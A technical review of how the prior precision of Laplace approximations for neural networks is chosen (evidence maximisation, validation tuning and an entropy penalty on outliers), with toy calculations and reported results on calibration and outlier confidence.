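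Online Laplace can improve predictions on familiar inputs because it changes the trained weights as well as their variances. A small convolutional network trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 80.5% accuracy, against 77.4% for a network with a cross-validated prior precision. Immer and colleagues also used the evidence to rank about 40 architectures per dataset, and its rank correlation with test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 69% on a dataset of clothing images. Daxberger and colleagues found that the online version was reliable only when the Gaussian covered all the weights. They recommend it when no well-trained network or good starting settings are available, and post-hoc last-layer Laplace otherwise.

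The evidence formula assumes that ŵ is a minimum of the training loss, where the slope is zero, but the online version uses the formula during training, before the weights reach a minimum. Immer and colleagues derived the missing slope term and found that including it did not help. Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, later gave a better reason for leaving it out. At each step, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, for which the evidence has an exact formula when the outputs are numbers with Gaussian noise. The online objective is a lower bound on that evidence. If training reaches a point where neither the weights nor α change, the bound is exact and the result satisfies MacKay's original stopping condition.

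Lin and colleagues tested this on five small regression datasets, using networks with 50 hidden units. The weights moved close to the optimum of the linear approximation but did not reach it. Online Laplace had the best test log-likelihood or came a close second on every dataset. However, the evidence peaked very early in training, before the test error reached its minimum, so high evidence partway through training is not a reliable reason to stop.

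Post-hoc tuning often violates the same assumption, since people rarely train a network to a minimum. Suppose layer B's undetermined weight started at 3 and weight decay had not yet reduced it. Then ‖ŵ‖² would be 9.9 instead of 0.9, and MacKay's rule would give an α of 1.0 instead of 10.1. On a toy regression problem, Antorán and colleagues found that tuning α this way gave error bars wider than the spread of the training targets. To fix this, they keep the network and its curvature unchanged but compute ‖w‖² from the weights that minimise the linearised network's loss. In the example, this would set the undetermined weight to zero.

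Normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside a network, cause a related problem. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by a positive constant doesn't change the network's predictions. Weight decay can therefore always reduce the loss by shrinking those weights further, so the loss has no minimum. Antorán and colleagues show that the error bars then depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights, unless each normalised group of weights has its own prior precision.

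The rescaling problem of ReLU networks, described in the first section, also affects the α that maximises the evidence. Pal and Rai demonstrate this with a two-weight network, f(x) = c·max(0, ax), for which they derive the best α exactly. When a = c = 1 and the total squared input is 100 times the noise variance, the best α is 0.50. Tripling a and dividing c by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but the best α falls to 0.11. Pal and Rai solve this by converting the network to a standard scaling before computing the evidence.

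### Why outliers do not enter the evidence

All four terms of the evidence come from the training set and the trained weights. The training inputs affect the fit and the curvature, and no other inputs are used. Better optimisation and curvature estimates would make the evidence more accurate, but it still would not depend on outliers.

The exact evidence has the same property, so the Laplace approximation is not responsible for it. Suppose we add an outlier x* to the training set without a label. To compute the probability of the labels we do have, we must sum over the labels that x* might have had. For any weights w,

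p(0 | x*, w) + p(1 | x*, w) = 1

so the outlier multiplies the integrand by 1 and the evidence stays the same for every α. A network that is 99.9% confident on x* satisfies this equation just as well as one that is 50% confident. MacKay points out in a footnote that these models assign probabilities to labels given the inputs and do not predict the distribution of the inputs. An unusual input is therefore neither evidence for a particular α nor evidence against it.

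The evidence does penalise overconfidence on the training inputs. By the chain rule of probability, it equals

p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

where the model predicts each training label from the labels before it, so a confident wrong prediction lowers the evidence sharply. Immer and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence as a form of cross-validation on the training data. But all of these predictions are for inputs from the training distribution. Tuning α on held-out labels has the same limitation.

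Evidence maximisation can still improve results on outliers as a side effect. In experiments by Immer and colleagues, a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with online Laplace separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house-number photographs better than their baseline did. The training objective did not reward this separation, so the improvement may not hold for a different network or kind of outlier.

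### Could the right prior make up for it?

A Bayesian can reply that a correct prior makes a separate term for outliers unnecessary. Suppose the true weights are drawn at random from the prior and the network with those weights generates the labels. The exact Bayesian prediction for any input is then the probability of its label given the training data. On average over such draws, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, on outliers and familiar inputs alike. Layer B's 99.6% confidence would not be a mistake under these conditions. If undetermined weights are typically about 0.3 in size, like the determined ones, the undetermined direction can hardly change a logit of 6.

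This argument assumes that the weights the data do not determine come from the same distribution as the weights they do, with a single α for both. Training gives no way to check this. The argument also assumes that the outlier's label follows the same rule as the training labels. That may hold for a cat photographed in unusual light, but random noise is neither a cat nor a dog, and a prior over the weights of a cat-or-dog classifier cannot express this. Even exact inference with a standard prior would not guarantee sensible uncertainty, as D'Angelo and Henning found for infinitely wide networks.

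In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay treats each prior as a hypothesis about the world and recommends trying many of them. He warns that if a prior matches the world poorly, the α with the highest evidence will often not give the best predictions on new data. He considers such a failure useful because it reveals a bad assumption. His example is image reconstruction, where choosing α by evidence gave very poor results and led researchers to look for better priors. *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011) includes his reply to the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which he agreed that people should use large models they believe in and not favour simpler ones for arbitrary reasons.

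MacKay's approach works when we can tell from the data that a prior is bad, but for undetermined weights we cannot tell this from the training labels. If we give the undetermined weight in layer B its own prior precision, α₂, and leave α at 10.1 for the other ten weights, MacKay's rule for α₂ reduces to 0/0 because that weight's curvature and trained value are both zero.

| α₂ | Change in log evidence | Confidence on the outlier |
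|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 72.0% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 57.5% |

All four priors explain the training labels equally well, but they lead to different confidence on the outlier. A little information about the weight can even cause evidence maximisation to favour a prior that makes the network more confident there. For example, if the curvature in this direction were 0.1 and the trained weight were still zero, the log evidence would be 2.3 higher at α₂ = 10 than at α₂ = 0.001. Preferring one of the other priors requires information that the training labels do not contain, such as a belief about how the function behaves away from the data, or a set of outliers on which the network should be uncertain.

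## Does evidence maximisation make real networks overconfident?

Toy layer B showed how evidence maximisation can choose an α so large that the Laplace approximation barely changes the network's confidence. In experiments on real networks, a photograph classifier stayed overconfident, with a mean confidence of 69% on outliers, while other networks became far too unsure about their own test data. This underconfidence arises mostly when the trained weights don't fit the assumptions behind the evidence formula.

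With two classes, a Laplace approximation never raises confidence, so evidence maximisation cannot make the network more confident than it already was. At worst, it yields an α so large that confidence falls less than it should.

### A photograph classifier that stayed confident on outliers

In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured its confidence on three sets of outliers: house numbers, scenes such as bedrooms from the LSUN collection, and CIFAR-100 images.

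| | House numbers | Scenes | CIFAR-100 | Mean confidence | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 77.5% | 71.3% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default settings | 70.6% | 63.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Last-layer Laplace, empirical Fisher | 58.0% | 50.0% | 59.0% | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 62.8% | 62.6% | 70.8% | 65.4% | 0.940 |

The default Laplace approximation lowered mean confidence by 7 points, but left it above the 10% expected from a network that is completely unsure between ten classes. It also separated outliers from familiar photographs no better than the plain network did. The ensemble separated them better, but required five times as much training. Results were similar for a handwritten-digit network, where confidence on outliers fell from 75.0% to 67.5% and AUROC went from 0.965 to 0.962.

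On the ordinary test sets, the default Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error of all the methods compared, despite its 69% confidence on outliers.

Daxberger and colleagues probably chose α by evidence maximisation here, since it is the default in their library and they describe this version as the default. But their appendix lists the training settings for this experiment without saying how they chose α, and in a separate test on real-world data shifts they chose it using validation labels. For this experiment, they report results for only one α per method, so the results cannot show whether a different α would have worked better with the same Gaussian.

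The third row of the table suggests that the curvature estimate matters too. The version in that row replaces the Gauss-Newton matrix with the empirical Fisher, built from the squared gradients of the loss on the actual training labels. Suppose a two-class network assigns probability p to the correct label of a training example. The example's curvature in the logit is p(1 − p) under Gauss-Newton and (1 − p)² under the empirical Fisher. For p = 0.99, these are 0.0099 and 0.0001.

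The empirical Fisher therefore gives a much lower curvature for a network that fits its training labels very well, which makes the posterior wider at any given α. This may explain much of the further drop in confidence from 69.0% to 55.7%, which came with slightly worse calibration on familiar images.

### The same function with different values of α

Pal and Rai measured how much the scale of the ReLU units affects the α with the highest evidence. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on pictures of clothing, then made 20 copies. In each copy, they multiplied every hidden unit's incoming weights by a random factor and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. About two thirds of the factors lay between 0.37 and 2.7.

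The copies computed the same function to within rounding error, but evidence maximisation gave them different values of α, the largest 4.14 times the smallest. For at least one test image, the probabilities that two copies assigned to the same class differed by 0.26. Copies with longer weight vectors got smaller values of α, as expected from MacKay's rule (α = γ/‖ŵ‖²), and the correlation between log α and ‖w‖² was −0.97.

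Ordinary training varies α much less than rescaling does. When Pal and Rai trained the network 20 times from scratch, the standard deviation of log α was 0.016, compared with 0.356 for the rescaled copies. But training runs could all end at a similar scale and still give a poor α.

Pal and Rai fitted a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to all layers of a plain convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, without artificially rescaling the network, and chose α by maximising the evidence. The network seems to have been underconfident. Averaged over three training runs, its accuracy was 77.4%, but its mean confidence was only 52.6%.

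Their remedy, canonicalisation, moves every network to a standard scale before fitting the Gaussian. For each hidden unit, let s be the length of its incoming weights (including the bias) and t the length of its outgoing weights. Rescaling the unit changes s and t but not their product. Canonicalisation chooses the scale at which

s^(1−ρ) = t^ρ

where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0, every unit has incoming weights of length 1, and at ρ = 1 it has outgoing weights of length 1. At ρ = 0.5, the two lengths are equal, which makes the whole weight vector as short as possible. A unit with s = 4 and t = 1, for example, ends up with s = t = 2, and its s² + t² falls from 17 to 8.

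One layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so for most values of ρ the algorithm must sweep through the network repeatedly. It always converged within 200 sweeps, although convergence is proven only for ρ = 0.5. Evidence maximisation then chooses ρ and α together. The algorithm converts every rescaled copy of a network to the same standard version, so all copies get the same α and the same predictions. On the clothing pictures, this lowered ECE from an average of 0.068 to 0.039.

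| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidence maximisation | 77.4% | 52.6% | 0.877 | 0.248 |
| With canonicalisation | 77.3% | 64.3% | 0.734 | 0.130 |

In both rows, ECE equals the gap between accuracy and mean confidence. That happens only if the network is underconfident in practically every confidence bin. Canonicalisation closed about half the gap, so the scale of the hidden units cannot be the only cause of the underconfidence.

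Pal and Rai also tested last-layer Laplace on a larger residual network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, which was about 79% accurate. Its mean confidence was 90.0% without the Laplace approximation and 81.3% with it, using the α that maximised the evidence. After Pal and Rai randomly rescaled the network's channels without changing its function, the same procedure gave a mean confidence of 56.3%. Evidence maximisation therefore left the same function slightly overconfident at one scale and severely underconfident at another. Canonicalisation brought confidence back to about 81%.

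ResNet-50's original scale was already close to the standard one, and Pal and Rai credit its normalisation layers with keeping the scale stable during training. The weights that feed into these layers have an arbitrary scale of their own, so Antorán and colleagues gave each normalised group its own prior precision. According to Pal and Rai's summary, a second 2022 paper by Antorán and colleagues proposed a prior that adjusts for differences in how strongly weights affect the output. Canonicalisation does not work on networks with normalisation layers unless the Gaussian covers only the last layer.

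Pal and Rai did not test any of these networks on outliers. Canonicalisation made the convolutional network more confident on familiar photographs, and it may well have done the same on outliers.

### A language model trained without weight decay

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large pretrained model without changing its original weights. It adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V, to each selected weight matrix and trains only U and V. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. Three of their four tasks were to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the fourth was to sort news articles by topic. Each task had between 64 and 4,096 labelled examples, and they set aside a fifth of these for validation.

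The researchers trained the 786,432 LoRA weights without weight decay and fitted a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to all of them. They then compared evidence maximisation, validation tuning and a new method that estimates α before fine-tuning.

The new method looks at the pretrained model's errors. Let rₙ be the gap between the label of example n and the probability that the pretrained model gives it, and let gₙ be the gradient of that probability in the weights that LoRA will adapt. Suppose the right update to these weights is a random draw in which every entry has variance θ. The same update moves the predictions for all examples, so the errors on two different examples are correlated:

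average of rₙrₘ ≈ θ gₙᵀgₘ

A least-squares fit over all pairs of examples gives θ, which is then used to calculate α. This took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

The table averages the results over the four tasks, with 1,024 and 4,096 labelled examples. For AUROC, the outliers were news articles for the review tasks and film reviews for the news task. The score measured how much predictions from different draws of the weights disagreed, rather than confidence, so the plain network has no such score.

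| Choice of α | NLL, 1,024 | NLL, 4,096 | ECE, 1,024 | ECE, 4,096 | AUROC, 1,024 | AUROC, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.071 | 0.060 | – | – |
| Evidence maximisation | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.333 | 0.116 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Estimate before fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Validation tuning | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The plain network was overconfident, and evidence maximisation made it severely underconfident. With 64 examples, evidence maximisation had an average AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, while the other two choices reached about 0.80. On the news task it reduced accuracy from 86% to 40%, which is possible because the task has more than two classes.

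A poorly calibrated network could still detect outliers well. With 4,096 examples on the news task, evidence maximisation had an ECE of 0.145 but the highest AUROC of the three methods (0.946, against 0.922 for validation tuning).

On familiar inputs, choosing α carefully also gained little over temperature scaling, which is much simpler. With 1,024 examples, temperature scaling on the validation data brought the plain network's average NLL to 0.24, almost the same as tuning α on that data achieved.

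Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to training without weight decay, which leaves the weights away from the posterior peak, where the evidence formula assumes they are. They found that evidence maximisation gave values of α orders of magnitude below their own estimate.

A rough calculation with MacKay's rule shows how this can happen. LoRA starts U at zero and V at random values, and without weight decay nothing shrinks the entries of V that the training data leave undetermined. With LoRA's usual initialisation, the squares of these starting values add up to about 128 in this model. For a two-class task with 819 training examples, the effective number of parameters γ cannot exceed 819, so α could be at most about 6. On the product-review task, the α with the lowest validation loss was about 400. (The limit on γ holds for the full Gauss-Newton matrix, and the Kronecker-factored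 version can exceed it.)

To test their explanation, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues retrained the LoRA weights with the weight decay that matched their estimate of α. Evidence maximisation then gave values of α close to this estimate, with similar NLL and calibration, and separated outliers better when there was little data. The plain network also became well calibrated, so the choice of α after training mattered much less. However, the new weight decay lowered accuracy on the smallest training sets. They tried only one strength of weight decay, so it remains unclear whether evidence maximisation would also have corrected a badly chosen one.

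Their own estimate of α sometimes had the opposite fault. It assumes that U and V are both random, which makes the variance of their product proportional to 1/α². The linearised Laplace approximation keeps only the terms in which one matrix varies and the other stays at its trained value, and the variance of these terms is proportional to 1/α. The two therefore require different values of α as the thin matrices get wider. At the largest width tested on product reviews, the estimate was 247, while the best value on validation data was 63. Using the estimate made the posterior too narrow and gave an NLL of 0.28 instead of 0.19.

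### High evidence and good predictions

Even for weights at the peak of the posterior, the α with the highest evidence may not give the best predictions. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that the evidence measures how well the prior predicts the training labels, whereas users care how well the posterior predicts new ones. The evidence is the product of the probabilities assigned to each training label given the earlier ones, so a prior whose predictions start badly but improve quickly with data can have low evidence and still lead to an excellent posterior.

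In a hypothetical example with ten training labels, a model with a narrow prior gives each label a probability of 0.7, however many labels it has already been trained on. A model with a wide prior gives each of the first three labels a probability of 0.1 and each of the other seven 0.95.

| | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (all ten labels) | 0.028 | 0.0007 |
| Probability of the last seven labels, given the first three | 0.08 | 0.70 |
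| Probability of the next label | 0.7 | about 0.95 |

The evidence is 40 times higher for the narrow prior, but the wide prior would predict the next label better. Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It leaves out the factors for an initial part of the data, as in the table's second row.

A narrow prior corresponds to a large α, so in a case like this one, evidence maximisation would choose too large an α and leave the posterior too narrow. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate a similar case, in which the prior with the highest evidence is so narrow that it excludes the best weights. But they find that evidence maximisation can lead to underfitting as well as overfitting, so their argument does not predict the direction of the error. Their argument also concerns new data from the training distribution. The conditional version uses the same training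 labels and contains no more information about outliers than the evidence does.

Lotfi and colleagues also report that evidence can be negatively correlated with test performance across network architectures, whereas Immer and colleagues had found rank correlations of up to 97%. The scale of the weights might explain some such disagreements. Pal and Rai compared two networks with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units. After canonicalisation, the evidence was higher for the smaller network. Without it, they could reverse the ranking in all 400 comparisons by rescaling the smaller network strongly and the larger one only slightly, which left both networks' predictions unchanged.

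### What decides the direction of the error

Under MacKay's rule, anything that lengthens the weights without helping to fit the data lowers α, and so pushes the network towards underconfidence.

To add this effect to layer B from the previous section, suppose the layer shares its α with 100 weights elsewhere in the network that affect neither the training predictions nor the prediction on the outlier. Training to a minimum with weight decay would shrink these weights to zero, but without weight decay they would keep their initial sizes. The table includes a familiar input that resembles the outlier but has half its feature in the undetermined direction. The plain network is 99.8% confident on both inputs in every row.

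| Size of each leftover weight | α | Confidence on the familiar input | Confidence on the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 87.0% | 73.0% |

The leftover weights carry no information about either input, yet their size determines how confident the network is. If the network were right on 98% of such familiar inputs, weights of size 1 would happen to calibrate it well, smaller ones would leave it overconfident, and weights of size 3 would make it badly underconfident.

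The real networks follow a similar pattern. Daxberger and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, and their Laplace approximation was well calibrated on familiar images. Pal and Rai used 0.00001 for their convolutional network, which was underconfident by 25 points. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used no weight decay and found the largest calibration errors. The pattern is only suggestive, because these networks also differ in other ways. In particular, the well-calibrated network had a Gaussian over its last layer only, and Daxberger and colleagues found that Gaussians over all layers tend to underfit when α is chosen after training. Retraining the language model with weight decay is a cleaner test because the model and tasks stayed the same, and the underconfidence disappeared.

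In these cases, correcting the mismatch between weights and prior raises α, which narrows the posterior for both outliers and familiar inputs. A network that meets the evidence formula's assumptions is therefore more likely to be well calibrated on its test set, but it may also be more confident on outliers than the underconfident network it replaces.

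## How does the out-of-distribution penalty change the choice?

The evidence contains no information about outliers, so an obvious remedy is to include them in the criterion that chooses α. Kristiadi and colleagues did this in their first 2020 paper by rewarding high entropy on outlier inputs. They added this reward to validation tuning rather than to the evidence. Held-out labels limit how far the reward can lower α, which the evidence would not always do.

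### What validation tuning rewards

Validation tuning picks the α that gives held-out labels the highest log-probability. Daxberger and colleagues credit the method to a 2018 publication by Ritter and colleagues. Immer and colleagues write that most of Bayesian deep learning relied on validation data because earlier approximations did not estimate the evidence reliably.

Take a group of held-out inputs on which a two-class network has the same confidence c, and suppose it is right on a fraction r of them. The average log-probability of their labels is

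r log c + (1 − r) log(1 − c)

which is highest at c = r. Validation tuning therefore tries to match confidence to accuracy. A Laplace approximation can only lower two-class confidence, so if the plain network is right at least as often as its confidence implies, the best choice is the narrowest posterior available.

Toy layer B shows how much this can affect outliers. It has ten determined weights and one undetermined weight, and the plain network's logit is 6, which gives a confidence of 99.8%. Suppose 1,000 held-out inputs all have a feature of 0.5 in the undetermined direction, while an outlier has a feature of 5 there, instead of the 1 used in the earlier examples.

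| Errors on 1,000 held-out inputs | α from validation tuning | Confidence on held-out inputs | Confidence on the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | no upper limit | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 130 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 83.2% |
| 20 | 0.080 | 98.0% | 63.2% |

A fifth error lowers confidence on the outlier by 12 points, although it carries no information about the outlier. With 20 errors, validation tuning happens to give low confidence on the outlier without any penalty. Real validation sets can be as small as this one. Kristiadi and colleagues used 1,000 examples for their two-class photograph and digit tasks and 2,000 for tasks with more classes, all taken from the test sets.

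In the first row, the result depends on where the search stops. The documentation of laplace, the library that Daxberger and colleagues introduced, describes a grid search over 100 values of α from 0.0001 to 10,000. With two errors or fewer, this search would return 10,000, the largest value on the grid.

Validation tuning may also narrow the posterior because the approximation is poor. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the Laplace approximation is known to underfit severely. If averaging over the Gaussian worsens predictions on familiar inputs, a larger α reduces the damage and raises the held-out log-probability, regardless of its effect on outliers.

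Daxberger and colleagues write that Kristiadi and colleagues "found" that validation tuning causes overconfidence on outliers. The main text of Kristiadi and colleagues' 2020 paper argues for this but does not compare the values of α chosen with and without the penalty.

### The penalised objective

The penalty needs a second set of inputs, which are outliers and have no labels. With m held-out examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and m outliers x̃ᵢ, Kristiadi and colleagues choose the α that maximises

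(1/m) Σᵢ [ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ H(x̃ᵢ) ]

Both terms use the predictions of the Laplace approximation. H is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities:

H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ(x) log pₖ(x)

The entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Kristiadi and colleagues set it to 0.25 in their experiments. They used images of uniform noise as outliers.

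The formula for the objective in the original paper is missing a pair of brackets. It is written as a minimisation, with a minus sign before the sum and a plus sign before the entropy. The minus sign should also apply to the entropy, because the outlier in that term has the sum's index, which places the term inside the sum, and because the text calls it the negative entropy. If the minus sign applied only to the log-probability, the method would reward confidence on outliers, the opposite of its purpose. Kristiadi's 2022 doctoral thesis and the 2021 review by Daxberger and colleagues both give the objective as a maximisation with a plus sign.

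For two classes, adding the penalty can never raise the chosen α. Without the penalty, the method picks the α with the best validation score. With the penalty, it picks an α with a worse score only if that α gives higher entropy on the outliers, and for two classes only a lower α can do that.

The same reasoning limits how much the penalty can worsen predictions on familiar inputs. The average validation loss can rise by at most λ times the gain in entropy, which is at most λ log C for C classes. With λ = 0.25, this limit is 0.17 for two classes and 0.58 for ten. The limit for ten classes still allows a large drop in the probability of the correct label, for example from 95% to 53%.

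Kristiadi and colleagues also suggest a variant that replaces the entropy with the log-loss against a uniform target, which is the average loss if the outlier's label were random. In this variant, λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs. With λ = 0.25, the method minimises the expected log-loss on a stream in which one input in five is an outlier with a random label.

The two versions behave similarly when confidence on the outlier is near 50%, but not when it is very high. Lowering confidence from 99.8% to 98.4% raises the entropy by only 0.06 but cuts the loss against a uniform target by 0.93. The uniform target therefore rewards small improvements on very confident outliers more than the entropy version does.

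### A worked example

Suppose now that the network is right on every held-out input, so that validation tuning alone would favour the largest possible α. The held-out inputs still have a feature of 0.5 in the undetermined direction and the outlier a feature of 5. For layer B, the two logit variances are

v(familiar) = 40/(100 + α) + 0.25/α

v(outlier) = 40/(100 + α) + 25/α

The first term comes from the ten determined weights and is about 0.4 for any α up to 10. The confidence formula from the first section gives these results for λ = 0.25.

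| α | Confidence on familiar input | Confidence on outlier | Validation log-loss | λ × entropy | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 86.0% | 0.005 | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 64.6% | 0.016 | 0.162 | 0.146 |
| 0.01 | 86.0% | 54.8% | 0.151 | 0.172 | 0.021 |

The last column is the entropy reward minus the log-loss, calculated before rounding. Of these four values, 0.1 is the best, and a finer search gives 0.12. Evidence maximisation gave 10.1 for the same layer.

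Lowering α from 10 to 1 raises the log-loss on the familiar input by only 0.001, while the reward rises by 0.081. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the log-loss by 0.135, but the reward rises by only 0.010 because confidence on the outlier is already close to 50%.

This example favours the penalty because the outlier's feature in the undetermined direction is ten times the familiar input's. The outlier's variance from that direction is therefore 100 times as large, so α can fall a long way before confidence on the familiar input changes much. The penalty works less well when the outlier's feature is smaller.

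| Outlier's feature in the undetermined direction | Best α | Confidence on familiar input | Confidence on outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 98.6% | 65.9% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 95.9% | 86.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 98.3% | 98.3% |

When the outlier's feature is 1, its variance from the undetermined direction is only four times the familiar input's. Lowering the network's confidence on the outlier requires a much lower α, which leaves the network underconfident on familiar inputs that it always gets right. Its confidence on the outlier is still 86%.

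In the last row, the outlier has the same features as the familiar input, like the fox that a network cannot tell from a dog. The penalty lowers both confidences by 1.5 points and gains nothing in separation. It stops there because λ is small. Writing z for the logit after division by the Laplace factor, the objective is log σ(z) + λH, and its slope in z is zero where

z σ(z) = 1/λ

For λ = 0.25, the solution is z = 4.07, which gives a confidence of 98.3%. For λ = 1, it is z = 1.28, and the network would be only 78% confident on familiar inputs that it always classifies correctly.

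These examples use a single outlier, but a real tuning set contains many, and the penalised objective averages over them. If they are all noise images that stand out clearly in the features, the chosen α may be low enough for noise but too high for a photograph from another dataset.

### How to set λ

The user has to choose λ by deciding how much extra log-loss on familiar inputs to accept for a given gain in entropy on outliers. Tuning λ by validation log-probability would return zero, because the α that maximizes that score is by definition the one found without a penalty. Tuning it only by entropy on the outliers would return the largest value allowed.

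In layer B, with an outlier feature of 5, the choice does not matter very much.

| λ | Best α | Confidence on familiar input | Confidence on outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 99.2% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 98.6% | 65.9% |
| 1 | 0.063 | 97.4% | 61.7% |

A twentyfold increase in λ lowers α by a factor of about four. λ matters far more when the outliers resemble familiar inputs, as the case of identical features showed.

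The effect of a given λ also depends on whether a paper divides the sums by the number of examples. The 2020 paper uses equal numbers of held-out examples and outliers and divides by that number. Daxberger and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all held-out labels and the entropies of all outliers without dividing either sum. The two versions agree if the sets are the same size. With 2,000 held-out examples and 10,000 outliers, λ = 0.25 in Daxberger and colleagues' formula has the same effect as λ = 1.25 in the 2020 paper's formula.

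Trying the penalty takes some extra programming because the laplace library's tuning function accepts a custom loss but has no separate argument for outlier inputs.

### Adding the penalty to the evidence

One could also try to combine the penalty with evidence maximisation by choosing the α that maximises

log evidence(α) + λ Σⱼ H(x̃ⱼ)

This would remove the need for held-out labels, but it would still require outliers. A brief literature search found no published work that does this, although there may be related work on other approximate Bayesian methods.

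The effect on MacKay's rule is easy to derive. For two classes, entropy falls or stays the same as α rises. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

α = γ / ( ‖ŵ‖² + 2λ Σⱼ |dH(x̃ⱼ)/dα| )

The penalty therefore lowers α, just as a longer weight vector would. Unlike the original rule, this equation may have several solutions, because the entropy term depends on α in a complicated way. Each step also requires predictions for every outlier.

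The sum would no longer be a marginal likelihood, because no probability model of the training labels produces the extra entropy term. The factor exp(λΣH) would favour values of α that make the network uncertain, but it would not be a true prior on α, because the entropy comes from the posterior predictions, which depend on the training labels. The combined score would also be a doubtful basis for comparing architectures, since a network could raise it by being less certain about noise without explaining the training labels any better.

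The scale of the penalty is also a practical problem. In layer B, lowering α from 10 to 0.1 reduces the log evidence by 18.1. A single outlier can add at most 0.17 to the objective when λ = 0.25, so the result depends on how many outliers the user includes. The table assumes identical outliers, each with a feature of 5.

| Number of outliers | Best α | Confidence on familiar input | Confidence on outliers |
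|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 1.05 | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 96.5% | 60.1% |

The extra copies add no information, yet they change α by a factor of more than 200. Averaging the entropy over the outliers would stop the copies from changing α, but the penalty would then be too small to have a noticeable effect.

Dividing the log evidence by the number of training examples has the opposite problem, because the terms that depend on α do not grow in proportion to the dataset when α is tuned after training. With 50,000 examples, the difference of 18.1 would become 0.0004 per example, compared with a gain of 0.14 from the average penalty, so the penalty would almost entirely determine α.

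A more basic difficulty is that the evidence, tuned this way, does not measure how confident the final predictions are on familiar inputs. It counts against a small α only because a wide prior describes the determined weights poorly. In the worked example, validation log-likelihood kept α from falling below about 0.1 because it measures that confidence.

The difference is clearest if the undetermined weight has its own prior precision, α₂, which the laplace library permits. As an earlier section showed, the log evidence is the same for every α₂, but the entropy on the outlier keeps rising as α₂ falls. Penalised evidence would therefore push α₂ towards zero for any positive λ, and confidence would approach 50% on both the outlier and the held-out inputs. Penalised validation tuning would stop at about 0.12, because the held-out inputs have a small feature in the same direction, so losing confidence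 on them worsens the fit to their labels.

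## Did penalised tuning lower confidence on outliers?

Confidence on outliers fell in nearly every test in the first 2020 paper by Kristiadi and colleagues, and on scaled-up noise it often fell almost to the level of guessing. Confidence on familiar inputs also fell, by as much as 28 points. But the researchers used the penalty to tune every Laplace approximation in the paper, so the results do not separate the penalty's effect from that of the approximation. A later paper by the same three researchers comes closer to separating them.

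### Two classes and scaled-up noise

Kristiadi and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for handwritten digits and ResNet-18, a larger residual network, for photographs. They set λ to 0.25, tuned α on images of uniform noise, and averaged the results over ten trials. For the two-class tests, they used only the two classes in each dataset that were hardest to tell apart. The outliers were 2,000 noise images with every pixel multiplied by 100.

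| | Familiar, plain network | Familiar, temperature scaling | Familiar, last-layer Laplace | Noise, plain network | Noise, last-layer Laplace | AUROC, plain network | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% | 0.002 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 90.5% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% | 0.113 | 0.995 |
| House numbers | 99.4% | 98.2% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% | 0.505 | 0.998 |
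| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% | 0.015 | 0.936 |

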